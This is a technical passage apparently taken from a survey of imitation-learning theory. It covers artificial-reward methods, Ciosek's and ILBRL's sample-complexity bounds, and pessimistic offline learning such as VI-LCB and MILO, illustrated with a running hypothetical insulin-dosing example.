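A learner that knows how the environment responds can return to the states an expert would visit. Mimic-MD does this by solving a special optimisation problem. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers developed a simpler method that turns the demonstrations into an artificial reward and trains the learner on it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

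### A reward of 1 for the expert's choices

*Random Expert Distillation* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019) begins with a thought experiment in which the learner receives a reward of 1 whenever it takes a deterministic expert's action, and 0 otherwise. Any learner that maximises this reward copies the expert exactly. The dataset contains only some of the expert's choices, so the learner can receive 1 for every state-action pair in the data and 0 for all other pairs. This reward stays fixed during training, so one run of reinforcement learning is enough, whereas inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial methods have to keep revising their reward as the learner changes.

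The artificial reward also helps in states that the expert never showed. Suppose the clinicians in the demonstrations hold the insulin infusion when glucose is in range and raise it when glucose is high, but no demonstration includes a patient with very high glucose. In that state, both actions earn 0. At each step, raising the infusion brings glucose back to "high" with probability 0.7 and holding it does so with probability 0.1; otherwise glucose stays very high. Assume for simplicity that a patient who has come back stays in the demonstrated states as long as the learner copies the clinicians. With γ = 0.9, those states are worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. In the very high state, raising is then worth 8.6 and holding 7.9, so the learner raises the infusion, whereas behaviour cloning has no basis for choosing between the two actions.

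But the artificial reward gives the same 0 to every state-action pair outside the data, whether it is harmless or deadly. If the learner can return to the demonstrated states in two steps through a dangerous state or in three steps safely, it prefers the dangerous route.

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) uses a similar reward but gives 0 to everything the learner does, even when it copies the expert. The effective reward for copying therefore shrinks as the learner improves.

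When states and actions are continuous, a learner almost never meets the same state-action pair twice, so a reward of 0 or 1 provides too little information to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore use a smooth version called random expert distillation (RED). They take a neural network with random weights and train a second network to reproduce its output on the expert's pairs. The second network's error tends to be small near those pairs and larger elsewhere. The reward is e^(−σ × error), with σ chosen so that the expert's pairs earn close to 1.

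With four demonstrations per task, RED did about as well as GAIL or better on four of five simulated robot tasks, and worse on the fifth. In a driving simulator with a single human demonstration, it covered on average 64 per cent of the track before a collision, compared with 14 per cent for cloning and 11 per cent for GAIL. Part of this advantage may come from a penalty for ending an episode far from the expert's data, which Wang and colleagues applied only to RED and a close variant. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reports that RED performs worse when expert data are sparse. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) reports that RED can also have problems when the learner's first policy is far from the expert's.

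### Ciosek's theorem

Wang and colleagues did not prove that a policy with a high artificial reward also earns a high true reward. Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a proof for finite MDPs, and Ciosek presented the paper at the ICLR conference in 2022. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The expert is deterministic.
- The expert's policy forms a Markov chain that can get from every state to every other and does not run in a fixed cycle.
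- The learned policy forms such a chain too.

Proposition 1 then says how many expert transitions N are enough for the learner's long-run distribution over state-action pairs to be within a total variation distance of ε from the expert's, with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner's average true reward per step is then at most ε below the expert's, for any reward between 0 and 1. In the form that corresponds to the published lemmas, the condition is

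N ≥ max{800 S, 450 ln(2/δ)} × t_mix³/ε²,

where t_mix is the expert's mixing time. An earlier version of the proof estimated the frequency of every state separately, and its bound grew with S² instead of S.

In the insulin example, 800 S is 80,000 and 450 ln(2/δ) is about 1,660, so the first expression determines the bound. For a loss of at most ε = 0.1 per step, the bound is 80,000 × 10³/0.1² = 8 billion expert transitions, or 160 million episodes of 50 steps.

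### The expert would earn almost the full artificial reward

This number comes from scoring the expert on the artificial reward. The expert would earn 1 at every step except in states missing from the dataset, so its average would be 1 minus the share of time it spends in those states. The learner maximises the artificial reward, so its average must be at least as high.

Ciosek limits the share of time in missing states by comparing the frequencies in the dataset with the expert's true long-run frequencies. The missing states have a frequency of zero in the dataset, so their true frequency cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions. In the version that Smith and colleagues later used, this distance is at most

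ν + √(8 S t_mix/N)

with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−ν²N/(4.5 t_mix)), for any ν > 0. With 8 billion transitions the square root is 0.001, and ν can also be 0.001 with a negligible risk of failure. The learner then goes without the artificial reward in at most 0.2 per cent of its steps.

This way of counting requires far more data than necessary. A dataset can give a poor estimate of how often the expert visits each state and still contain the states where the expert spends nearly all its time. If the transitions were N independent draws, the average share of the expert's time in missing states would be at most S/(2.718 N), by the same argument as for cloning. About 15,000 independent draws would bring it down to 0.24 per cent, which is small enough for the rest of the proof. The true requirement is higher because consecutive records resemble each other and the theorem requires 95 per cent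 certainty, but it would grow as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

### Earning it forces agreement with the expert

A step with an artificial reward of 1 is a step on which the learner does what the expert would have done. If the learner earns this reward 99.8 per cent of the time, it must agree with the expert for long stretches, on average about 500 steps. At the start of a stretch it may be in an unusual state, but while it acts like the expert its state distribution approaches the expert's. Ciosek shows that the starting state can reduce the total true reward of a stretch by at most 4t_mix compared with the expert's average. Let κ be the share of steps without artificial reward, and μ_E the expert's average true reward per step. There are at most about as many stretches as there are steps without artificial reward, so the learner's average true reward is at least

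(1 − κ)μ_E − 4 t_mix κ.

Each step without artificial reward therefore adds at most 1 + 4t_mix to the loss, or 41 in the insulin example. With κ = 0.002, the loss is at most 0.082 per step. Proposition 1 rounds 1 + 4t_mix up to 5t_mix, which raises the bound to the permitted 0.1. Without the rounding, 5.4 billion transitions would be enough.

The printed proof has a gap here. It treats the states in a stretch of a given length as an unselected sample of the expert's states. But a stretch ends because the learner has reached a state where it departs from the data, so the states in short stretches are unrepresentative.

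The inequality is nevertheless correct, and one can prove it without dividing the trajectory into stretches. Let h(s) be the total reward the expert would collect from state s onwards, in excess of its long-run average of μ_E per step. Because the influence of the starting state fades, h(s) lies between −2t_mix and 2t_mix. Whenever the learner copies the expert, its expected reward minus μ_E equals h(s) minus the expected value of h(s′), where s′ is the next state. Over a long trajectory these differences cancel, since each step adds what the previous step subtracted. When the learner doesn't copy the expert, it may earn nothing and may also move from the best state to the worst, which reduces the total reward by at most μ_E + 4t_mix. Multiplying by κ gives the same inequality.

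The guarantee holds for every true reward between 0 and 1, including a reward that is 1 on some set of state-action pairs and 0 elsewhere. The learner's frequency on any such set is therefore at most ε below the expert's, which bounds the total variation distance between their state-action distributions by ε.

The cost of 41 per step is finite only because the expert can recover from any state. In the environment that Rajaraman and colleagues built for their lower bound, neither the expert nor the learner can leave the bad state. Ciosek's assumptions exclude such environments, as well as learned policies that crash a helicopter beyond repair. The assumption about the learned policy concerns the outcome of training, so in general nobody can check it from the demonstrations alone.

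### Experts who do not always choose the same action

The method fails for a stochastic expert, and Ciosek concludes that no fixed reward can solve this problem. Some deterministic policy is optimal for any fixed reward, so reinforcement learning need not reproduce the expert's mixture of actions. If clinicians raise the infusion in half of all cases and hold it in the other half, both actions earn an artificial reward of 1. A learner that always raises it can earn the full reward while treating half of the patients differently from the clinicians.

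More data can make this kind of reward less useful, because rare mistakes enter the data and earn the same reward as the usual treatment. Suppose the clinicians continue the infusion on 9,999 of 10,000 visits to a state and stop it once by mistake. If stopping leads more reliably to other states in the data, the learner will stop the infusion every time it reaches that state. Wang and colleagues point out that if an expert sometimes takes every action, every state-action pair would eventually earn a reward of 1, and the learner would have nothing to learn from. They reply that behavioral cloning would succeed with that much data, but their reply does not cover a moderate number of records from several clinicians who treat the same state differently.

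Ciosek warns against using the method in safety-critical environments without first checking its assumptions, and notes that the bound can be very loose when the expert takes a long time to mix. The learner also needs an environment to practise in. In Ciosek's experiments with simulated robots, each learner that used reinforcement learning took 500,000 steps. Practising on the patients in the insulin example would bring back the trial and error that imitation was supposed to avoid.

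### ILBRL: the same reward without live practice

Smith and colleagues removed the live practice in 2023. Their algorithm, Imitation Learning by Batch Reinforcement Learning (ILBRL), has three steps:

1. Combine the expert data and the supplementary data into one dataset.
2. Give every state-action pair that appears in the expert data a reward of 1, and every other pair a reward of 0.
3. Run an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the combined dataset and return the policy it finds.

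In the example with very high glucose, the supplementary data would contain patients in that state, some whose infusion was raised and some whose infusion was left unchanged. The data would show that raising the infusion returns patients to the demonstrated states sooner.

For the theoretical analysis, the offline algorithm is phased Q-learning, with calls to the parallel sampler simulated from the supplementary data. Smith and colleagues make four assumptions:

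1. The expert's policy and the learned policy are deterministic.
2. The expert's policy, the policy that produced the supplementary data and the learned policy each form a Markov chain that can get from every state to every other and has no fixed cycle.
3. The policy that produced the supplementary data visits every state-action pair with a long-run frequency above some p_min > 0.
4. The transition matrix of the policy with the highest average artificial reward has S distinct eigenvalues.

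Assumption 4 is a technical condition on how this policy's chain approaches its long-run frequencies. It can fail in harmless cases. For example, if every state is drawn independently from the same distribution, the chain reaches its long-run frequencies in one step, but the assumption fails because all the eigenvalues except one are zero. Smith and colleagues use the assumption in only one lemma and believe it could be relaxed.

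Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 gives the data sufficient for an average true reward at most ε below the expert's per step, and for a total variation distance of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Let t_E and t_X be the mixing times of the expert's policy and the supplementary policy. The expert data must contain

max{32 S t_E(1 + 4t_E)²/ε², 72 t_E(1 + 4t_E)² ln(4/δ)/ε²}

transitions. The number of supplementary transitions is of order

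(t_X/p_min) × t_E⁸β⁶/(ε⁸(1 − λ)⁶) × log(1/p_min) log²(SA/δ) log(t_Eβ/(ε(1 − λ))).

Assumption 4 introduces β and λ. The 
size of the second-largest eigenvalue is λ, which lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when the influence of the starting state fades slowly. The slow two-state chain that switches with probability 0.034 has λ = 1 − 2 × 0.034, or about 0.93. The length of the vector of artificial rewards, multiplied by a factor of at least 1 that measures how close the eigenvectors are to being parallel, is β.

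### Four sources of error

The proof uses Ciosek's result that each step without artificial reward costs at most 1 + 4t_E. To lose no more than ε = 0.1 of true reward per step in the insulin example, the learner may lose at most 0.1/41 = 0.0024 of artificial reward per step. Smith and colleagues divide this allowance equally among four sources of error, so each gets q = 0.00061:

| Source of error | Largest loss of artificial reward per step | How to reduce it |
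|---|---|---|
| Phased Q-learning maximises a discounted total, not the long-run average | β(1 − γ)/(1 − γλ) | Move γ closer to 1 |
| Phased Q-learning finds only a nearly optimal policy | (1 − γ)η, where η is its discounted loss | More supplementary data |
| The expert data are unrepresentative by bad luck | ν | More expert data |
| The expert visits states that a typical dataset of this size lacks | √(8 S t_E/N) | More expert data |

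The last two rows come from Ciosek's bound on missing states. The first two rows are new, because Ciosek assumed that the learner maximises the artificial reward perfectly.

Moving from discounted to average reward requires a long horizon. With γ = 0.98, a reward 500 steps away counts for only 0.00004 of its size, so the best discounted policy may give up a lot of later reward for a little now. To limit the difference, Smith and colleagues adapt a theorem from Kakade's *Optimizing Average Reward Using Discounted Rewards* (2001). If all 100 states earn an artificial reward of 1 and the eigenvectors are at right angles, β is 10. With that β and λ = 0.93, keeping the table's first error below q requires an effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) of about 234,000 steps.

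The mixing time of the policy with the highest average artificial reward gives a simpler bound that doesn't need Assumption 4. Wherever this policy starts, its discounted total reward is within twice its mixing time of its long-run average reward divided by 1 − γ. The discounting error per step is therefore at most 2(1 − γ) times the mixing time. If the mixing time is again 10, an effective horizon of 32,800 steps is enough, which is still far more than the 50 steps that correspond to γ = 0.98.

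The theorem requires N, the amount of expert data, to be at least 32 times S t_E(1 + 4t_E)²/ε², but the constant derived in the proof is 128. The proof keeps the error from missing states below a quarter of the allowance, which gives 8 × 4² = 128. Dividing the allowance in two, as Ciosek did, gives 8 × 2² = 32. In the insulin example, the printed formula gives 5.4 billion expert transitions and the derived one 21.5 billion.

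Dividing the allowance unequally justifies the smaller number. If half goes to missing states and a sixth to each of the other three sources, the constant 32 is correct, but the 72 in the second expression must become 162. The first expression is still larger in the example, so 5.4 billion transitions are enough. The supplementary data must then be somewhat more accurate, which changes the amount needed only by a constant factor.

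### Where the eighth power comes from

The number of supplementary transitions grows as 1/ε⁸, so halving the permitted loss multiplies it by at least 256. The exponent follows from the formulas for phased Q-learning:

- The allowance q for each source of error is proportional to ε. To keep the discounting error below q, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) must grow as 1/ε.
- The number of calls per phase is of order 1/(q²(1 − γ)⁴), apart from a logarithm. The factor 1/q² contributes 1/ε² and the horizon contributes 1/ε⁴, which makes 1/ε⁶.
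- The number of phases K is about ln(4/(q(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ), which grows as 1/ε times a logarithm. To simplify the final formula, Smith and colleagues replace this expression by a bound that grows as 1/ε².

Multiplying 1/ε⁶ by 1/ε² gives the eighth power. With the original expression for K, the same proof gives 1/ε⁷ with an additional logarithm.

In the insulin example with the shorter horizon of 32,800 steps, phased Q-learning needs about 630,000 phases with 6 × 10²⁶ calls each. Simulating all these calls from a supplementary policy with p_min = 0.00025 takes around 10³⁹ transitions.

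Other methods for maximising an average reward need much less data. *Towards Tight Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Average-Reward MDPs* (Jin and Sidford, 2021) also uses discounted problems, but its algorithm needs only about t_mix/ε³ samples per state-action pair if every policy has a mixing time of at most t_mix. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (Zurek and Chen, 2025) achieves the best possible worst-case rate, with a bound of SA/ε² times the span, which is the largest difference in h(s) between any two states for the best policy. The paper also proves this bound for datasets of fixed size, and its algorithm does not require the span as an input.

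Both results assume a generative model, so a batch learner would still have to simulate the samples from its records. With a span of 40 and the allowance q in place of ε, Zurek and Chen's rate is about 4 × 10¹⁰ samples, or 10⁸ calls to the parallel sampler. Ignoring constants and logarithms, simulating them would take about 10¹⁵ transitions instead of 10³⁹. The eighth power therefore comes from phased Q-learning and this proof, and we can infer little from it about how much supplementary data the problem itself requires.

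### Comparison with cloning

Smith and colleagues write that cloning needs far more expert data because it ignores how one action affects later states. Their theorem does not show this. ILBRL assumes an expert whose rule stays the same at every step, so the relevant bound for cloning is the one for a fixed rule, an average loss of at most 4SH/(9n) per episode. A loss of 0.1 per step, or 5 per episode, therefore takes 444 demonstrations, or about 22,000 transitions. By Markov's inequality, 20 times as many are enough for 95 per cent certainty:

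| Method | Sufficient expert transitions | What else the learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 440,000 | Nothing |
| Ciosek's method | 8 billion | A live environment |
| ILBRL, constant as printed | 5.4 billion | Supplementary data |
| ILBRL, constant as derived | 21.5 billion | Supplementary data |

The guarantees cover different settings, even when expressed in the same units. The figure for cloning applies to episodes of 50 steps, after which the learner restarts and earlier mistakes have no further effect. The other figures apply to the long-run average of a process that never restarts.

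In such a process, cloning can do much worse. Suppose the expert visits a state once in 100,000 steps and the demonstrations don't include it. The cloned policy has to guess there and may pick an action that keeps it in that state for 10,000 steps on average. It would then spend about 9 per cent of its time in a state that the expert leaves at once, and could lose 0.09 per step. A learner that maximises the artificial reward can use the supplementary data to identify this action and choose one that leads back to the demonstrated states instead. If this is the only missing state and the learner's optimisation is perfect, it misses the artificial reward no more often than the expert would, which is once in 100,000 steps. Its loss is then at most 41/100,000, or about 0.0004 per step.

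For this reason, the amount of expert data ILBRL needs does not depend on the episode length H, whereas the number of transitions sufficient for cloning grows in proportion to H. With the derived constants, however, ILBRL's bound on expert data is smaller than cloning's only for episodes longer than about 2.4 million steps. A better count of the missing states would make this threshold much lower.

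In Ciosek's method, the supplementary data replace the live environment but not the demonstrations, since the two bounds on expert data differ only by a constant factor. The supplementary data also do not show what the expert would do in a state missing from the demonstrations. The learner knows only how to get back from such a state, and it can rely on that knowledge only if the supplementary policy tried every action in every state, including the dangerous ones.

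## 2020 to 2026: data that leave parts of the environment unseen

ILBRL's guarantee assumes that somebody has already tried every action in every state, including dangerous ones such as stopping the insulin of a patient with very high glucose. In the bound of Smith and colleagues, the amount of supplementary data therefore grows without limit as the rarest state-action pair becomes rarer. For a single simulated call to the parallel sampler, their formula gives:

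| Long-run frequency of the rarest pair | Sufficient transitions for one call | Average occurrences of that pair among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400 | 690,000 | 1,700 |
| 1 in 4,000 | 9.3 million | 2,300 |
| 1 in a million | 3.8 billion | 3,800 |
| Never | No finite number | – |

If a dangerous action is made rarer, people therefore still have to take it just as many times, spread over more records. Even a perfect simulation would need every state-action pair to appear once for each of the many calls that phased Q-learning makes.

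### Full and partial coverage

A weaker requirement is that the data contain the state-action pairs the expert uses. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure this with a single number. Let d(s, a) be the share of time that the policy we want to match spends in a pair, and μ(s, a) the share of records that show this pair. Then C is the largest value of d(s, a)/μ(s, a) over all pairs. (In discounted problems, d gives later steps less weight.)

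C is 1 if the records come from the policy itself, and infinite if the policy uses a pair that never occurs in the data. Partial coverage means C is finite for one policy, such as the expert's, while full coverage means it is finite for every policy.

Suppose the clinicians in the insulin example use 100 of the 400 pairs, all equally often. A dataset that contains all 400 pairs equally often has C = (1/100)/(1/400) = 4. If instead a fifth of the records come from the clinicians, C is at most 5 whatever the other records contain, so the dataset doesn't need to include any case where insulin was stopped for a patient with very high glucose.

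Partial coverage alone does not protect the learner, because its policy may lead to parts of the environment that the data do not cover. Training must also discourage the policy from leaving the covered parts.

### Pessimism

A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of each state-action pair, and the penalty is larger when the dataset has fewer records of that pair. The learner therefore treats a pair with no records as bad.

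Rashidinejad and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a single decision. One treatment always earns a reward of 1/2, while the others earn 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. Suppose there are three inferior treatments, and 1,000 records include one for each of them and 997 for the good treatment. With probability 58 per cent, at least one inferior treatment's only record shows a reward of 1, and a learner that picks the highest average chooses such a treatment. More data need not help, because for any dataset size of at least 500 records, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a problem with C at most 1.1 in which this learner loses nearly 0.3 on average.

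Their pessimistic learner subtracts √(ln(2A/δ)/(2N(a))) from each action's average, where N(a) is the number of records of that action. With δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 for the good treatment and 1.59 for the others. The good treatment scores 0.45 and the others at most −0.59.

The same idea works when actions have later consequences. Take the earlier two-state problem, with a reward of 1 when glucose is in range, 0 when it is high, and γ = 0.9. Add a third action, doubling the infusion. When glucose is high, doubling brings it back in range with probability 0.3 and otherwise causes a collapse, after which there is no more reward. The dataset contains:

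- 100 records of holding when glucose is in range, after which it stayed in range 80 times
- 100 records of raising when glucose is high, after which it came back in range 70 times
- one record of doubling when glucose is high, after which it came back in range

The learner estimates the next-state probabilities from these records and gives untried actions a value of zero, the lowest possible. With a penalty of 4/√N(s, a), the values when glucose is high are:

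| Action when glucose is high | Estimated value | Estimated value with penalty | True value if always used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | 7.4 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Double | 7.6 | −0.4 | 1.2 |

Without the penalty, the learner doubles the infusion because the only recorded patient whose infusion was doubled recovered. The penalty leads it to raise the infusion instead, as the clinicians did. Full coverage fails because several pairs have no records, so p_min is zero, but C is only about 1.6 for the clinicians' policy.

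The penalised value of raising is far too low, because a penalty of 0.4 at every step adds up to 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4. This does no harm as long as the ranking is right. In general, the argument has three steps:

1. If every penalty is at least as large as the error in the estimate, the learned policy really earns at least its penalised value.
2. The learner chose this policy because its penalised value is at least as high as that of the expert's policy.
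3. The expert's penalised value is below its true value by at most twice the penalties along the expert's path, once for the estimation error and once for the penalty itself.

In this comparison, the loss therefore depends only on how well the data cover the pairs the expert uses.

Kearns and Singh's deletion of rare pairs was an extreme form of pessimism. A penalty, like deletion, applies equally to deadly and harmless actions that nobody tried, so the learner may miss a treatment better than any in the records. For a hospital, that is usually a better mistake than choosing a deadly treatment. But the guarantee still covers only average reward.

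### From mixed data to pure expert data

Rashidinejad and colleagues add such a penalty to value iteration and call the result VI-LCB, where LCB stands for lower confidence bound. VI-LCB needs a reward in every record, so it is a method for offline reinforcement learning rather than imitation. It works as follows:

1. Divide the N records at random into about ln(N)/(1 − γ) parts, one for each round.
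2. In each round, use a new part to estimate the rewards and the next-state probabilities.
3. Update the value of each pair as in value iteration, and subtract a penalty proportional to 1/((1 − γ)√m), where m is the number of records of that pair in this part.
4. In each state, keep the previous value and action unless the new value is higher.

As in phased Q-learning, using new records in each round keeps the estimated values independent of the new samples.

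Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average loss of discounted reward is at most √(SC/((1 − γ)⁵N)), where C now refers to the optimal policy. If C exceeds 1 by no more than about 1/N, almost all the data come from the expert, and the bound improves to S/((1 − γ)⁴N). The bound then shrinks in proportion to 1/N, as it does for behaviour cloning, instead of 1/√N.

The transition between these two rates is easiest to see when actions do not affect later states, for instance if each patient needs only one decision. For this case Rashidinejad and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound that agree up to logarithms:

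√(S(C − 1)/N) + S/N.

The second term comes from states in which the right action never appears in the data. The first comes from having to compare actions by their noisy rewards, and it disappears when C = 1. With 100 states and no constants, the formula gives:

| C | Records for a loss of 0.01 | Records for a loss of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure expert data) | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1.25 | 270,000 | 25 million |
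| 4 | 3 million | 300 million |

The learner therefore needs far fewer records when the data come only from an expert, especially when the permitted loss is small. It gets this benefit without knowing C. In a state where the right action is at least ten times as common as all others combined, the rare actions receive much larger penalties, so the learner almost certainly chooses the right one.

Copying the most common action in every state, without looking at rewards, would not work. If C = 1.25, up to a fifth of the records can show wrong actions. These would be in the minority in every state if they were spread evenly, but if they are concentrated in a few states, they can form the majority in states that account for nearly a quarter of decisions. The learner then chooses wrongly in all of those states, however many records it has.

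When actions do affect later states, the lower bound is S/((1 − γ)²N) + √(S(C − 1)/((1 − γ)³N)), which does not match the upper bound for data that are nearly but not quite pure. The proof is more complicated in this case because a rare action can seem to lead to a state so valuable that the action's penalty no longer rules it out. In 2021 Rashidinejad and colleagues conjectured that VI-LCB is still optimal in this range, apart from its dependence on 1/(1 − γ).

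### MILO: pessimism without rewards

An imitating learner usually has no rewards to which it could apply a penalty. Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, solve this with an algorithm called MILO. It uses a small set of expert state-action pairs and a large set of supplementary transitions:

1. Fit a model of the environment to the supplementary data.
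2. For every state-action pair, calculate a limit σ(s, a) on the model's error, and set the penalty to H × min(σ(s, a), 2).
3. Find the policy that comes closest to the expert's behaviour in the model while collecting as little penalty as possible.

Step 3 measures closeness using the cost function under which the policy compares worst with the expert. If the cost can be anything between 0 and 1, the worst case is a cost of 1 on every state-action pair that the policy visits more often than the expert, and 0 elsewhere. The difference in average cost is then the total variation distance between the policy's visit frequencies and the expert's. MILO thus minimises this distance plus the average penalty, and computing this sum requires no actions in the real environment.

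In a finite MDP, σ(s, a) is about √((S ln 2 + ln(2SA/δ))/(2N(s, a))). In the insulin example, a pair without records has a penalty of 100, and one with 10,000 records still has a penalty of 3.1. The penalty falls below 1, the largest loss the opponent can assign to a step, only after about 100,000 records of the pair. With fewer records, the learner prioritizes avoiding unfamiliar pairs over resembling the expert.

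Chang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the loss per episode is at most

8H² × (average of min(σ, 1) over the expert's pairs) + 2H√(ln(2|F|/δ)/(2n_E)),

where n_E is the number of expert pairs and |F| the number of cost functions available to the opponent. The first term is an application of the Simulation Lemma. The average covers only the pairs that the expert uses, so partial coverage is enough. The expert may also act at random and need not be optimal, whereas ILBRL requires a deterministic expert.

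In the insulin example, the formula requires about 225,000 expert pairs to keep the loss to at most 5 per episode with 95 per cent probability, if we allow all 2⁴⁰⁰ cost functions that take only the values 0 and 1. It also requires 2.5 billion supplementary records of each pair the expert uses, or 10¹² in total if all 400 pairs are equally common. The corresponding figures for ILBRL were 5.4 billion and 10³⁹. However, MILO's figures assume independent records and episodes of 50 steps, while ILBRL's apply to a process that never restarts.

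Supplementary data improve this guarantee only if other people also took the expert's actions in the expert's states. Adding the expert's own transitions to the supplementary set secures partial coverage, but the guarantee is then no better than if the model were fitted to those transitions alone. This is because the bound depends on C divided by the size of the set, and C rises as the expert's share of the set falls.

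Chang and colleagues tested a neural-network version of MILO on five simulated robots, with supplementary data from policies that scored 25 to 66 per cent as high as the expert. Removing the penalty generally made MILO worse. When the supplementary data came from policies that scored about half as high as the original ones, MILO stayed at 99 per cent of the expert's score on a four-legged robot but dropped from 96 per cent to 1 per cent on a two-legged runner. Chang and colleagues used the data-collecting policy's score as a stand-in for coverage, which they did not measure directly.

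VI-LCB could also do without true rewards if it used ILBRL's artificial reward. The argument for pessimism applies to any policy the data cover, including the expert's. Ciosek's limit of 1 + 4t_E on the loss from each step without artificial reward also holds for discounted rewards, because the learner loses value only where it departs from the expert. Partial coverage would therefore be enough for a deterministic expert, so most of ILBRL's demand for dangerous actions comes from phased Q-learning, not from its reward. With γ = 0.98, C = 4 and a permitted loss of 0.1 per step, the published rate requires about 3 × 10¹³ supplementary transitions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

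### When poor demonstrations help and when they hurt

MILO uses supplementary data only to learn how the environment responds. A learner could also learn from the actions in that data, since some may be as good as the expert's, but it would risk copying the bad ones. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that ordinary cloning from imperfect human data trains a robot to repeat people's mistakes.

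Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*, calculate how much this costs. In their model, each trajectory comes from a deterministic expert with probability η and from another policy with probability 1 − η. If the learner clones all N trajectories without distinguishing between them, its average loss per episode is at most of order

(1 − η)(J_E − J_O) + SH² log(N)/N,

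where J_E and J_O are the values of the expert's policy and the other policy. More data reduce only the second term. If clinicians earn 45 per episode, the others earn 25, and a tenth of the trajectories come from clinicians, the first term is 0.9 × 20 = 18.

With unlimited data, the cloned policy takes each action as often as it appears in the dataset for the same state and step. The policy therefore reproduces the dataset's visit frequencies and earns the same average reward, 0.1 × 45 + 0.9 × 25 = 27.

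Whether extra data help depends on where the other policy's actions occur:

| What the supplementary data contain | Effect on cloning |
|---|---|
| The expert's own policy | The loss falls as if all trajectories were demonstrations, in proportion to SH²/N |
| Worse actions in the expert's states | A loss remains however much data there is |
| Only states that the expert never visits | The guarantee is the same as for the demonstrations alone |

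For the last case to hold from the first step, the supplementary episodes must also start in different states from the expert's.

Li and colleagues' results on simulated robots were consistent with this. They gave each learner one expert trajectory. Adding trajectories with noisy actions in the expert's states made cloning worse than using the expert trajectory alone, while adding the training history of a reinforcement learning agent made it better.

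A learner can reduce the harm by weighting the records. The ideal weight of a state-action pair is its frequency under the expert divided by its frequency in the combined data. Suppose that in 5 per cent of the expert records, a patient has high glucose and the clinicians raise the infusion, and that they never stop it in this state. In the combined data, raising the infusion in this state makes up 3 per cent of records and stopping it makes up 2 per cent. Unweighted cloning would stop the infusion in 40 per cent of such cases. With the ideal weights, each record of raising has weight 0.05/0.03 = 1.67 and each record of stopping has weight zero, so the learner always raises the infusion.

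In their method, WBCU, Li and colleagues estimate these weights by training a second program, a discriminator, to distinguish expert records from the combined data. But they prove that weighting cannot improve on plain cloning if the discriminator scores each state-action pair separately. A pair missing from the expert data then gets a weight of zero, so the learner learns nothing new from the supplementary records.

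Any improvement must come from a discriminator that gives similar weights to similar pairs. For example, if the clinicians raised the infusion in one glucose band, the discriminator might give a similar weight to raising it in the next band. Li and colleagues prove that WBCU can then outperform cloning under certain smoothness conditions. In a medical application, someone would have to check that similar readings call for similar treatment.

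Two earlier methods, DemoDICE and SMODICE, derive their weights from matching visit frequencies. They search for a policy whose long-run visits to states and actions resemble the expert's, rather than comparing single records with the expert's. Both use the ratio of how often a policy would visit a state-action pair to how often that pair occurs in the data. Weighting each record by this ratio gives an estimate of the policy's visits without running it.

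According to Smith and colleagues, DemoDICE minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities, while SMODICE allows a broader class of divergences. DemoDICE uses its weights for cloning, though an extra term in its objective makes them differ from the ideal ratio. SMODICE also covers expert records that show states but no actions.

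Like ILBRL's artificial reward, matching visit frequencies accounts for where actions lead, so the learner can learn to return from states the expert never showed. But Chang and colleagues point out that, in theory, methods of this kind, including DemoDICE and SMODICE, require data with full coverage.

### Stopping when the environment has changed

A pessimistic learner must act even in states where its data support no action. The data may also describe an environment that has since changed. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) let the learner stop instead of acting.

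They consider a training environment and a test environment whose transition probabilities may differ in any way. The learner has m complete expert trajectories from the first. From the second it has n trajectories that show only the states the same expert reached, just as dashcam videos from a new city show where people drove but not how they steered. The learner has to produce a policy and a stopping rule that meet two conditions:

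- In the training environment, it rarely stops.
- In the test environment, its average cost up to the moment it stops is at most slightly higher than the expert's would be under the same stopping rule.

A learner can meet the first condition by never stopping, or the second by stopping immediately. Meeting both is hard because the learner never sees the expert's actions in the test environment.

For deterministic experts, the algorithm, SeqRejectron, works as follows:

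1. From a given class of policies, keep those that agree with every expert action in the training data.
2. Choose any one of them as the base policy.
3. Using the test trajectories, choose a small group of the others as validators.
4. Run the base policy, and stop at the first state in which any validator would act differently.

All remaining policies fit the training data equally well, so any of them could be the expert's. Where they disagree, the data do not determine the right action. Such disagreements are rare in the training environment because every validator matched the expert in all m demonstrations.

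Running every remaining policy as a validator would cause too many stops, but a few validators are enough. Suppose we draw 19 validators and one candidate at random from the same distribution. By symmetry, the probability that the candidate alone is the first to depart from the base policy is at most 1 in 20 on any trajectory. Goel and colleagues use the minimax theorem from game theory to show that some choice of validators gives a similar limit for every candidate, including the unknown expert.

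When m and n are equal, the stopping rate in training and the additional cost, as a fraction of the maximum cost per episode, are both of order √(log|Π|/n), where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The insulin example has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies with a fixed rule. By the explicit bounds, about 39 million trajectories of each kind are enough to guarantee, with 95 per cent probability, that the learner stops in at most 1 per cent of training episodes and, in the test environment, loses at most 1.75 per episode before stopping. Limiting the class to a million policies would reduce the number of trajectories needed of each kind by a factor of ten.

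The guarantee requires that someone has already recorded an expert in the changed environment, so it does not cover a change that nobody has yet observed. It also sets no general limit on how often the learner stops in that environment, so a policy that stopped at the first step for every patient in a new hospital could satisfy both conditions.

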